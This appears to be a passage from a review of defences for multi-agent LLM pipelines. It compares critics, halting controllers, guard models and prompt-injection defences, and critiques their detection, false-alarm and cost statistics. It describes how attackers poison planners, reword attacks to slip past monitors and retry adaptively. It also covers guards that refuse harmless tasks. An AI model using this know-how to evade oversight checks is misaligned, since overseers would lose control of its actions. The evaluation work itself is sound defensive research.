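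Failed outputs could also explain the pattern. For R1, the edit distance, the deviation score and the share of plans flagged by the critic are all exactly zero in every task, with and without attacks. No other model produced identical harmless plans in all four tasks, and the planner's temperature setting of 0.3 allows random variation. If the software could not read R1's answers and stored an empty plan each time, the distance between any two of those plans would be 0. Each empty plan would also have a distance of 1 from any reference plan, so CrossAgentConsensus would flag every run.

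Wang instead attributes the zeros to R1's step-by-step reasoning, which supposedly filters out the attack. The results for o1, another reasoning model, don't support the idea that reasoning generally has this effect. Reordering the priorities moved o1's medical plans to a distance of 0.75, compared with 0.20 for harmless plans. The 100% detection rate is not evidence that CrossAgentConsensus can recognise an attack, whether R1 resisted the attacks or failed to produce readable plans.

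### False alarms from a check on the whole plan

A critic can also judge a plan by a written policy, without comparing it with another plan. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach against misuse by authorised employees. An employee sends a request that sounds routine, and the planner divides it into three steps that each look acceptable but together break company policy. For example, one step retrieves customer records and a later one publishes them to an outside service. The critic, a Mistral-7B model, reads the complete plan before any agent starts work and must cite the policy clause that the plan would violate.

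To measure false alarms, Ahad and colleagues wrote ten harmless requests that resembled the attacks but stayed within policy, for instance by asking for totals instead of individual records. The planner failed to produce a plan for two of them. The check approved the other eight, so the researchers report a false-alarm rate of 0%.

With only eight plans, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 32%. A check that wrongly flagged 32% of harmless plans would still approve eight in a row about once in 20 attempts. The two failed plans do not count towards the rate, but an employee would have received nothing in either case. At most eight of the ten harmless requests could therefore have led to a completed task. The study did not test completion because its pipeline only simulated the agents' work.

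Alongside the 0%, Ahad and colleagues report that the plan check and a rule-based check on data flows together caught all ten confirmed attacks. However, their definition of a confirmed attack includes a flag from the plan check, so this detection figure also needs care. The plan check flagged ten of the plans from all 14 attack requests.

The same experiment contains a critic score with a fixed threshold. A Llama-3.1-8B model rated policy violations from 1 to 5, where high is bad, and a score of 4 or more counted as a violation. It also rated versions of the 14 requests that complied with the policy. The published scores are enough to calculate the effect of other thresholds:

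| Flag at or above | Attack requests flagged | Compliant versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 4 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 5 | 4 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Ahad and colleagues put this judge's false-alarm rate at 36%, which includes one compliant version that scored 3. At the threshold of 4 that they used for attacks, the rate is 29%. No available threshold gives both high detection and few false alarms, because ten of the 14 attack requests and four compliant versions all scored exactly 4. A finer scale might separate the attacks from the compliant versions, if the judge could use it consistently.

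The Mistral check approved all five compliant versions that the Llama judge had scored at 3 or above. Having to cite a clause may explain the difference, since a vague suspicion is not enough to justify a flag. But the two checks also ran on different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the model.

A detector built for a different kind of attack can raise many more false alarms. PromptGuard, a classifier built to detect prompt injection, flagged all eight harmless plans but only 11 of the 14 plans from attack requests. These attacks contained no injected instructions, so it was apparently reacting to features that ordinary business plans also have.

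### Harmless tasks completed

Some defences do not flag plans, so task completion is the natural measure of how much they disrupt harmless runs. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* proposes DescGuard, which rewrites the description of a new worker agent before the planner sees it. A language model removes exaggerated emphasis, extracts what the worker does, what it needs, what it returns and when it can be used, and restates only that. A second model call checks each of these three stages. The defence deletes statements about how the planner should plan or what other workers should do.

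The test ran a team of seven workers on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems for AI assistants. When there was no attack, the pass rate was 84.31% without DescGuard and 82.35% with it. These rates fit 43 and 42 correct answers out of 51, a difference of one task. Under one of the attacks, the defended system passed 86.27%, or 44 tasks, which is more than the undefended system passed without an attack. Repeated runs of the same system could easily produce differences this small.

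The plans also changed little. The average number of subtasks fell from 2.00 to 1.96, and the share of subtasks with excessive demands rose from 39.6% to 40.4%. When the researchers replaced their own worker descriptions with ones from public marketplaces, the average number of subtasks in harmless plans rose from 2.19 to 2.34.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because DescGuard processed the description of only one worker, a database manager. GAIA tasks mostly involve web pages, documents and media files, so the planner could probably lose some information about the database manager without failing many of them. A mistake in rewriting the description of the web-browsing worker, which took part in about 60% of the plans, could cause many more failures.

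*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals as well as task completion. Its system, TRIAD, runs a guard model before each tool call. The guard receives the user's task, the history and the proposed action, and returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". After an "update", the agent uses the guard's written advice to revise its plan and submits it again, up to three times.

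Sun and colleagues describe the guarded agent as nearly matching the unguarded one on 51 ordinary tasks without attacks, and present the result in a chart. They also ran a harder test on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. Across four agent models, TRIAD raised the average refusal rate on harmless tasks from about 2% to 16% and lowered the average completion score from 87 to 76 out of 100. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 176 harmless tasks. Abbasi and colleagues also found far more false alarms on harmless sessions that resembled attacks than on ordinary ones.

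The AgentHarm results also include ToolSafe, a defence that rates the safety of each tool call and applies a fixed threshold to the rating. Here are the results when the agent ran on Gemini-2.5-Pro:

| Defence | Harmless tasks refused | Score, all harmless tasks | Score, tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| ToolSafe | 10.2% | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| ToolSafe's guard model inside TRIAD | 19.9% | 69.8 | 83.0 |
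| TRIAD with its own guard model | 12.5% | 77.4 | 85.9 |

ToolSafe refused the fewest harmless tasks of the three defences but had by far the lowest score, so a developer who compared only refusals would have chosen the defence that did the most damage to harmless tasks. With TRIAD's own guard, nearly all of the loss came from refusals, since the tasks it let through scored about as well as they did without a defence. With ToolSafe, the agent also did badly on the tasks it attempted.

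The threshold may not be responsible for this loss. ToolSafe's agent writes its tool calls as plain text, and the software ignores calls it can't parse, so Sun and colleagues left ToolSafe out of their GPT-5.1 tests. When they put ToolSafe's guard model into TRIAD, which uses the structured tool calls that current models support, the score on attempted tasks rose from 59.1 to 83.0, although refusals almost doubled. The text format, the way ToolSafe responds to a warning, or both probably caused much of the loss.

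Sun and colleagues found that reasoning increased the guard's false alarms. They tested its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised refusals of harmful tasks from 97.7% to 98.3% (one more task out of 176) and refusals of harmless tasks from 36.9% to 42.6% (ten more tasks). Fine-tuning reduced false alarms. With the same agent, the fine-tuned guard refused 17% of harmless tasks, but the score for completing harmful tasks rose from 3.9 to 9.9.

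Sun and colleagues also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the harmless-task score and 100 minus the harmful-task score. TRIAD slightly lowered the GPT-5.1 agent's combined score, from 80.3 without a guard to 79.7. It reduced the harmful-task score from 21.7 to 13.7, but also reduced the harmless-task score from 82.4 to 74.1. The combined score gives lost help and prevented harm equal weight, which would suit few companies whose agents can transfer money.

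### Time and money

Sun and colleagues found that TRIAD, which checks every step, raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds with Qwen3-32B as the agent. A ten-step task would take about 51 seconds longer. The slowest step took 27.5 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds without the guard. In their attack tests, about 16% of the guard's checks led to a revision request. Harmless tasks should need fewer revisions, but the check itself still slows them down, and even the fastest step went from 0.54 to 3.14 seconds.

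Checks that run less often should add less delay. The plan check in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* needs one model call per plan. DescGuard needs at least six calls, three to rewrite a description and three to validate the result, but only when a worker joins the system. If that worker serves thousands of requests, the average delay added per request is negligible. CrossAgentConsensus generates a second complete plan for every request.

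Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, set out to measure protection, usefulness and cost in the same experiment. They built a simulated finance system with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud and compliance, and a fixed rule that makes the final decision. Each query runs once without interference and once with it, from the same starting database, and the researchers record the decision, the delay and the number of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The experiment covers twelve attack scenarios and five settings. One setting has no defence, so there are four defences to compare:

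- Prompt sandwiching changes only the instructions given to the agents.
- LlamaFirewall looks for prompt injection and for signs that an attacker has taken over the agent's goal.
- ToolSafe checks each tool call.
- IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence, looks for inconsistencies across the record of the whole run.

According to the paper's abstract, defences that only change the prompt preserved performance on harmless tasks but left attack success high. The guards that check tools or steps prevented some failures but reduced usefulness or added delay. IntegrityGuard allowed the fewest successful attacks, but it also reduced usefulness or raised costs. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, so a developer can't judge from it whether the extra protection is worth the drawbacks.

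One of Rahman and colleagues' measures could reveal damage that a completion rate misses. They grade every run from 0 to 100 with both fixed rules and AI judges, then average the two shortfalls as fractions of 100. A harmless run that scored 90 by the rules and 80 by the judges would have a shortfall of 0.15, even if it reached the right decision. A defence that made the agents' answers vaguer without blocking anything would increase the shortfall.

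Their system also shows why a baseline of harmless runs without the defence is necessary. A veto from any of the four required agents (policy, risk, fraud and compliance) rejects a transfer. If each agent wrongly vetoed 2% of legitimate transfers, independently of the others, the system would reject about 8% of them with no added defence, and only rejections beyond that baseline would be due to the defence.

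Reductions in running time and expense need as much scrutiny as increases. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, the attack that kept the web-browsing worker out of the plan cut average token use by 87% and running time by 42%, but the pass rate also fell from 84% to 37%, probably because the system skipped research that the tasks required. An overcautious defence that blocked web searches could produce the same apparent savings.

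Dividing the tokens used by the number of completed tasks does not correct for this. In that attack, the tokens used per completed task fell from about 1.8 million to 0.5 million, probably because the tasks that still succeeded mostly needed little research. A fair comparison uses only the tasks that the pipeline completes both with and without the defence, and separately includes the number it no longer completes with the defence.

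## Experiments on whether a flag stops the plan

A flag protects the user only if it stops the pipeline, and in Wang's *PlanFlip* the flag came too late to do that. Wang's September 2026 preprint, *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, tests the effect of halting by keeping the critic the same and switching halting on or off.

### Detection and enforcement

The detection probability *p*<sub>d</sub> is the critic's detection rate. The enforcement probability *p*<sub>e</sub> is the probability that the controller, the software that decides what the pipeline does next, halts the run after a flag. The pipeline stops an attack only if both happen:

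share of attacked plans stopped = *p*<sub>d</sub> × *p*<sub>e</sub>.

If the critic flags 90% of attacked plans and the controller only logs the flags, the share stopped is 0.9 × 0 = 0. A better critic would improve the log without stopping any more attacks. Even if 5% of flags stopped the plan (*p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.05), raising detection from 70% to 90% would stop only one more attack in 100.

An attack success rate alone can't show whether the pipeline failed to detect attacks or failed to halt after detecting them. A pipeline that detects most attacks but never halts has the same attack success rate as one that detects nothing.

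### Switching the halt on

In each run, a model writes a plan, critiques it and revises it over several rounds. The attacker adds one harmful step and puts it back after every revision. The controller logs any flag and continues if halting is off, but ends the run at the first flag if halting is on. Wang counts every halted run as a failed attack.

| Model | Attack success, halting off | Attack success, halting on | Harmless tasks halted |
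|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 2.0% | 1 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% | 0.0% | 0 of 50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 41.4% | 0.0% | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 0.0% | 1 of 50 |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% | 0.9% | 1 of 50 |

Across all attack types, attacks succeeded in about 288 of 692 runs with halting off and 4 of 692 with it on, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In a separate pooled set that also included open-weight models, the success rate fell from 48.3% of 203 runs to 10.8% of 194. Wang attributes all the remaining successes in that set to open-weight models whose flags never triggered a halt.

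Nearly all of this benefit comes from stopping attackers who can edit the plan. When the attacker could only plant instructions in a tool's output, the attack succeeded in 2 of 110 runs with halting off and 1 of 111 with it on. Such attacks succeeded more often, 12.3% of the time, on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

Wang also let 217 attacked runs continue through ten rounds of critique and revision, and none produced a clean plan. The attacker restored the harmful step after every revision, so a clean plan was hardly possible. Wang takes the result as evidence that revision can't repair an attacked plan, but revision might work better against an attacker who has only one chance to alter the plan.

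### A lower bound that the results contradict

The preprint's central theorem gives a lower bound:

attack success ≥ 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub> × *p*<sub>e</sub>.

Wang puts *p*<sub>d</sub> at about 0.71, so with halting on (*p*<sub>e</sub> = 1) at least 29% of attacks should succeed. The measured success rate in the pooled set was 10.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 15%. This contradicts the predicted lower bound, although Wang counts it as confirmation because 10.8% is less than 29%.

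The prediction for runs with halting turned off also fails. If *p*<sub>e</sub> is close to 0, nearly every attack should succeed, but only 48.3% did. Wang attributes the difference to runs that the model ended on its own. But the bound allows a rate of 48.3% only if *p*<sub>e</sub> is at least 0.73, which contradicts the claim that it is close to 0.

The bound is wrong because it assumes that every attack succeeds unless the controller halts the run. In reality, the planner may drop the harmful step, or the final plan may not achieve the attacker's goal. If *s* is the share of attacks that succeed when nothing halts them, and the critic is equally likely to flag the others, then

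attack success = *s*(1 − *p*<sub>d</sub> × *p*<sub>e</sub>).

With halting off, *s* is 48.3%. With halting on, the formula predicts 0.483 × 0.29, or about 14%, which is consistent with the measured 10.8%.

The bound also does not account for repeated checks. If rounds were independent, a critic that misses 29% of attacks in each round would miss only 2.4% in all three rounds. Real rounds are not independent, but extra rounds still help. For four of the attack types, with halting on, the harmful step was still active in 6% to 10% of runs after the first round and in about 4% after the third. With halting off, it was active in 36% to 56% of runs after the third round.

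Halting still depends on the critic detecting the attack. Wang had ten open-weight models write many versions of a harmful step and measured how often each version got past the same model's critique. For versions of medium difficulty, the share that got past ranged from 14% with Gemma-3-12B to 96% with R1-Llama-70B. With R1-Llama-70B as the critic, a halt would therefore have stopped only about 4% of these attacks.

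The range is about sevenfold on versions that are moderately hard to detect. The hundredfold range Wang describes comes from comparing one model's result on the easiest versions to detect with another model's result on the hardest.

### Verdicts that the controller can't read

The controller searches the critic's text for a safety flag and continues the plan if it finds none. Wang repeated the experiment with 200 tasks, and attack success with halting enabled was at most 1.0% for four of the five models. For Grok-4.3, it fell only from 62.2% to 31.7%. Halting was also less effective for Grok-4 on AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 76.8% to 47.3%, compared with a drop to 2.5% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

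Wang attributes both results to hedged or badly formatted verdicts that the controller could not read. In each case, 87% of the runs with halting enabled had no recorded halt signal.

Most of the 200 tasks were variants of the original 50, written by GPT-5.5. No attack against Grok-4.3 had succeeded on those original 50 with halting on. Grok-4 didn't have this problem on the 200 tasks, where its rate was 0.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic whose verdicts are readable on one set of tasks will give readable verdicts on another.

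Unreadable verdicts may not explain all the failures. The record would also contain no halt signal if the critic had clearly approved the plan, and Wang did not keep the critic's text for the main experiment, so some of the failures may be ordinary missed attacks. The percentages don't quite fit either. If 87% of Grok-4.3's runs had escaped halting and the usual 62.2% of those attacks had succeeded, the overall attack success rate would have been about 54%, not 31.7%.

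Many attacks also succeeded in Wang's simulations of two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangChain, even with halting. Adding it reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 24% in AutoGen and from 83% to 31% in LangChain. The tests used GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4. If each model had a third of the runs, Grok-4's unreadable verdicts could explain all the remaining successes only if attacks on that model succeeded 72% of the time in AutoGen and 93% in LangChain, so other failures probably contributed.

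A developer can require the critic to give its verdict in a fixed format, such as a single yes or no field, but the controller still needs a rule for verdicts that break the format. Treating them as flags would stop more attacks, but it could also stop most harmless plans if the critic's verdicts on those plans were unclear in the same way.

Software that runs such checks also has to either stop or continue when a check fails to run. The *Quickstart* guide to OpenAI's library of safety checks says that a failed check counts by default as not triggered, so the agent continues. Developers can switch on a strict mode that raises an error instead. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

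### Harmless tasks that ended in a halt

Wang ran the same 50 harmless tasks with each of the five models with halting on. The controller halted 4 of the 250 runs (1.6%), which was one false alarm for each model except Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates are imprecise. One false alarm in 50 tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%, and zero in 50 is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Pooling the models' results narrows the interval, but they all ran the same 50 tasks, so the 250 runs contain less information than runs on 250 different tasks would.

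All four halted plans contained cautious wording, such as a step to verify the user's permission, and the critic flagged this wording as a sign of danger. In the finance example, a planner that added a step to confirm the director's address could be more likely to trigger a halt than one that sent the report without checking. A developer who removed such steps would reduce false alarms but make the plans less safe.

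Wang's controller halted 1.6% of the harmless tasks, but Wang does not report how many of the others were completed, so the defence may have caused further failures that this figure leaves out. The halt rate may also be higher in a pipeline that stops a plan when the critic's verdict is unreadable, since Wang's controller let such plans continue.

### Four defences with halting on

Wang next compared four defences, all with halting on, using GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7:

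- Self-audit uses the planner's own model as critic.
- Cross-vendor audit uses a critic from another company.
- Restart discards a flagged plan and writes a new one, up to three times.
- Plan difference adds a threshold to self-audit and halts if the plan differs too much from a clean baseline plan.

| Defence | All models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan difference | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
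| Self-audit | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Restart | 5.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Cross-vendor audit | 10.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. There were 338 runs on eight tasks, and the percentages are consistent with 1 success in 87 runs for plan difference, 4 in 88 for self-audit, 4 in 76 for restart and 9 in 87 for cross-vendor audit. With so few successes, chance could easily explain every gap except the one between plan difference and cross-vendor audit.

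#### The plan-difference threshold

Plan difference uses the Jaccard distance, where high is bad:

distance = 1 − (elements in both plans) / (elements in either plan).

The controller halts if the distance exceeds 0.6. Suppose the elements are steps, the baseline is the five-step finance plan, and an attacker adds one step that sends the accounts to an unknown address. The distance is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, so the plan passes this check. If the attacker instead replaces two of the original steps, the distance is 0.57 and the plan still passes. Replacing three raises it to 0.75, and the controller halts.

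Wang's attacks also added a single step. If the rest of each plan stayed the same, the threshold could have caught few of them, and self-audit must have blocked most of the attacks that failed. If the planner reworded its other steps, the distance would be larger, but this would be true of harmless plans too. Wang gives no false-alarm rate for the threshold of 0.6, so we can't tell from the low attack success rate whether the threshold separates attacked plans from harmless ones. The low success rate also applies only to fixed attacks, since more than half of the attacks in the preprint's adaptive test evaded this defence.

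The defence needs a plan that the attacker has not altered. The pipeline can easily provide one if the attacker edits a finished plan, because it can store the original. But if the planner reads a poisoned document before writing, as in *PlanFlip*, the original is already corrupt.

#### Cross-vendor audit

Under cross-vendor audit, attacks succeeded only when GPT-5.5 wrote the plans. Claude Opus 4.7 audited those plans according to the main text, but Grok-4 did according to an appendix. GPT-5.5 audited the plans of both Claude models, and no attack succeeded against either.

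Wang concludes that vendors train their models on similar safety data, which gives the models the same blind spots. The table fits a simpler explanation, that Opus was a weak critic in this experiment and GPT-5.5 a strong one. When Opus audited its own plans, 14.8% of attacks succeeded, but none did when GPT-5.5 audited them. The attack success rate on GPT-5.5's plans rose from 0.0% to 33.3% when another model replaced it as critic. Shared blind spots alone can't explain why changing the critic's vendor reduced successful attacks on one planner and increased them on the other.

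The result is consistent with the high detection rates of CrossAgentConsensus, Wang's earlier check against a reference plan. A cross-vendor auditor reads the attacked plan, so wording meant to make the harmful step look legitimate can lead the auditor to accept it, whereas the planner that writes the reference plan never receives that wording.

### A controller trained to read verdicts

To deal with unclear verdicts, Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read the critic's text and answer HALT or CONTINUE. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives points for its answers and gradually learns to give those that score best. The points were:

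| Controller's answer | HALT is correct | CONTINUE is correct |
|---|---|---|
| HALT | +10 | −3 |
| CONTINUE | −10 | +5 |

Let *p* be the probability that HALT is correct. The expected points are

HALT: 10*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 3

CONTINUE: −10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 15*p*.

HALT scores better when 28*p* > 8, so the controller should halt when *p* is above about 29%. (The 29% in the lower bound has a different origin.) The general cost rule gives the same threshold, because a needless halt loses 8 points compared with the correct answer and a missed halt loses 20. Wang says the penalty for a missed halt is ten times the penalty for a needless one, but by this calculation it is 2.5 times, or 3.3 times if only the negative points count.

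A ratio of 2.5 is low for a pipeline that handles money. With the earlier costs of $20 for a needless halt and $5,000 for a missed attack, the right threshold was 0.4%. In practice, the controller might halt at probabilities well below 29%, because HALT was the correct answer in 59% of the test examples. If it learned to expect that share, evidence just strong enough to justify a halt in the test would mean only about a 0.03% chance of an attack in a pipeline where one plan in 1,000 is attacked.

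HALT was the correct answer only if the plan had been attacked and the critic had flagged it. If the critic had missed the attack, the correct answer was CONTINUE. The controller therefore learned to act on the critic's output rather than correct it.

Wang compared the controller with a list of 28 keyword patterns and with the same model before training, which received only instructions. Attack success here means the share of attacks after which the controller should have halted but continued:

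| Controller | Clear verdicts | Ambiguous verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Untrained model | 1.87% | 2.63% |
| Trained model | 1.84% | 0.71% |

Most of the improvement came from using a language model instead of keywords. Training made almost no difference on clear verdicts but lowered the rate by a further 1.9 percentage points on ambiguous ones.

Wang also tested 100 examples of each type of ambiguity. Training lowered attack success from 57% to 8% for verdicts that contradicted themselves, and from 46% to 8% for verdicts that shifted from round to round. For verdicts that were unclear about what they applied to, the rate fell from 3% to 0%, but the trained controller also halted every harmless task, while the untrained model had halted none. A controller that always answers HALT would also have reached 0%, so training made the controller worse for this type.

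The rates by type are hard to reconcile with the overall results. Wang reports an overall rate of 2.63% for the untrained model, but if the five types were equally common, its average would be at least 21%, even with no errors on the other two types. The types on which it did badly must have been rare in the larger test. A developer whose critic often contradicts itself should expect a much higher rate.

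These tests used short stand-ins, such as a sentence reporting a safety concern, instead of a critic's actual words, because Wang had not kept the text from the main experiment. The results therefore don't show whether the controller could have read Grok-4.3's verdicts. Wang's software treats any answer from the controller other than HALT as CONTINUE, so an unreadable answer can still let an attack through.

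### Actions that continue after a halt

A harmful action may still happen after the controller sends a stop command. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the functions that agent frameworks provide for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

Five of the six frameworks could pause for approval before an action. When one of two actions in the same step needed approval, all five held that action but still carried out the other during the pause. For example, if an agent posts the accounts to a shared folder in the same step as it asks for approval to email the finance report, the accounts will already be in the folder by the time an employee rejects the email.

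Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five frameworks. During the pause, LangGraph carried out all 577 actions set to run alongside an approval request but none of the 694 that came later. A pipeline that runs one step at a time would therefore avoid this fault.

The fault matters only if models plan parallel actions of this kind. On ten tasks written to test this, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural tasks from a public benchmark, models made their changes one after another, so the fault did not appear. But an injected instruction could make it appear, and that is when a halt matters most.

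Cancelling a run did not reliably stop it either. In all five Python frameworks, an action running in a separate thread could finish after the framework had reported the cancellation. Pauses can also make false alarms more harmful. When a LangGraph run resumes after approval, it repeats the interrupted step from the beginning, including any actions completed before the pause. If a critic wrongly flagged the finance plan in the middle of such a step and an employee approved it, the director could receive the report twice.

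Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

### Products in which a flag blocks the action

Wang's claim that no deployed framework stops automatically on a safety flag is true of the default settings Wang inspected but too broad in general. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation for its agent-building software describes checks that stop the run as soon as they are triggered. By default, a check on the user's request runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already have used a tool before the run stops. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the check.

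Coding agents already block flagged actions in everyday use. Anthropic has made its automatic check the default on several plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

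The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved, so its false-alarm rate was 0.9% if the users were right. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions and 99.3% of those with prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues count only three kinds of injected action in the 99.3% figure. Including deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

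These rates are per action at the boundary of the restricted environment, while Wang's are per plan. A harmful step that stays inside the boundary never reaches the reviewer.

A denial in Codex does not immediately end the task. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The system interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who thinks a denial was a false alarm can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still deny it.

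## Tests in which the attacker responds to the defence

A detection rate measured on fixed attacks doesn't predict how often an attacker who responds to the defence will eventually get through, because that attacker can change the attack and try again after each flag.

### The chance of getting through after several tries

Suppose a critic catches 95% of attacks, and an attacker makes eight independent tries. By the formula for repeated checks, the chance that at least one passes is

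1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 34%.

| Tries | Critic catches 95% | Critic catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 8 | 34% | 8% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% |

With the better critic, the attacker needs 69 tries instead of 14 for a 50% chance of success. That helps against a person typing by hand, but not against software that can make hundreds of tries.

Real tries are rarely independent. If the critic gives the same verdict however the attacker rewords an attack, the chance that at least one of eight tries passes stays at 5%. If the attacker learns from each flag, later tries are more likely to pass. For example, if the miss rate rises by five percentage points with each try, from 5% on the first to 40% on the eighth, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. A test on fixed attacks measures the 5% miss rate but doesn't show which of these cases applies.

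If the pipeline ends the session at the first flag, the attacker gets only one try, and the chance of success falls from 34% to 5%. A cap of three blocks in a row, like Anthropic's, allows three tries, for a 14% chance. But ending the session at the first flag also prevents the retries that let harmless tasks finish after a false alarm.

The attacker may also be able to start another session. In the finance example, a tampered document on reporting rules gives the attacker a new attempt whenever another employee requests a report, and eight such sessions bring the chance of success back to 34%. A developer can prevent this by counting flags for each document and account as well as for each session.

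### Attackers who search for a way through

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection, with both fixed and adaptive attacks. At each step, AttriGuard runs the agent a second time on tool outputs that a model has rewritten to tone down anything that reads like an instruction. If the agent proposes the same tool call both times, the call goes ahead. If the call disappears in the second run, AttriGuard blocks it, because text in the original tool outputs probably caused it. If both runs call the same tool with different arguments, a model decides whether the call still serves the user's task.

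AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still act the same way if the outside text were less forceful, whereas a critic judges the plan. AttriGuard therefore has no score or threshold. It also checks each call separately, so averaging can't mask a harmful step.

The fixed attacks came from AgentDojo and covered 882 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's aim. He and colleagues report that none of these attacks made a protected agent carry out the attacker's task. For the adaptive test, they drew 61 combinations at random and allowed up to 200 full attempts at each. The automated attacker knew the defence and the user's task, and could see which calls AttriGuard had blocked. They ran the same test on other defences, with these attack success rates for an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

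| Defence | Fixed attacks | Up to 200 tries | Up to 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier that screens text | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor, a model that removes injected instructions | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's actions with a run that hides the user's request | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

PromptArmor and MELON both stopped every fixed attack in this sample, but the adaptive attacker succeeded almost three times as often against MELON as against PromptArmor. PIGuard let three fixed attacks through, but the adaptive attacker succeeded less often against it than against MELON. A developer who chose among these defences by their results on fixed attacks could therefore have picked MELON, the weakest of the three against the adaptive attacker.

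AttriGuard's 6.6% is 4 successful attacks out of 61, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, 6 of 61 attacks succeeded, or 9.8%. The adaptive test used a stricter setting than the main tests with fixed attacks. The stricter setting seems to reduce completion of harmless tasks only slightly, since an agent on GPT-4.1-mini completed 68% of them with it and 71% with the usual one.

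The attack success rate against AttriGuard was 6.6% after 200 tries and did not rise by 500. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have grown to about 16%. Half of the successes came within the first six or seven tries.

He et al. found that every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular web page. Such a visit can pass for research on the user's task, so the agent proposed it even after AttriGuard had toned down the outside text. A critic would probably give this step a low deviation score too. The test excluded cases in which the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because AttriGuard isn't designed to handle them.

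The automated attacker was adapted from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which argues that defences that stop fixed attacks can fail once attackers adapt to them.

### Checks that don't read the attacker's text

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tool-Guard, a defence against an attack on the planner. The planner reads a description of every available tool before it chooses a step, so an attacker who tampers with one tool's description can make the planner misuse another tool.

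Before each tool call, Tool-Guard has a model make two yes-or-no checks. The first is whether the call fits the user's task and the steps completed so far. The second is whether the call's details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from the user's request or earlier tool outputs. If either check fails, Tool-Guard separates the tool's description from most of the others and asks the planner to plan again. It allows at most three attempts at the same call.

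These checks resemble a critic that judges one step at a time, but have no numerical threshold to adjust. They also never read the tool descriptions, just as Chrome's critic never reads web pages.

Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with an agent on GPT-4o-mini and an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The table converts their percentages to successful attacks out of 97:

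| Attack | Without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0 |
| Three versions reworded to satisfy the checks | 6 to 9 | 0 |
| First automated rewriting method | 15 | 2 |
| Second automated rewriting method | 13 | 0 |

The three reworded versions are a weak test. They add reassurances to descriptions that the checks never read, and they worked less well than the original attack even without Tool-Guard. The automated methods were stronger, but they succeeded in at most 15 of 97 tasks against an unprotected agent. The results therefore give little evidence of how well Tool-Guard would stop an attack that usually succeeds without it.

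Zero successes in 97 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. When Shi and colleagues repeated the fixed-attack test five times, an average of 0.8% of attacks succeeded, so the first automated method's two successes could be due to chance. The second check reads earlier tool outputs, and these results don't cover an attacker who can tamper with both those outputs and the descriptions.

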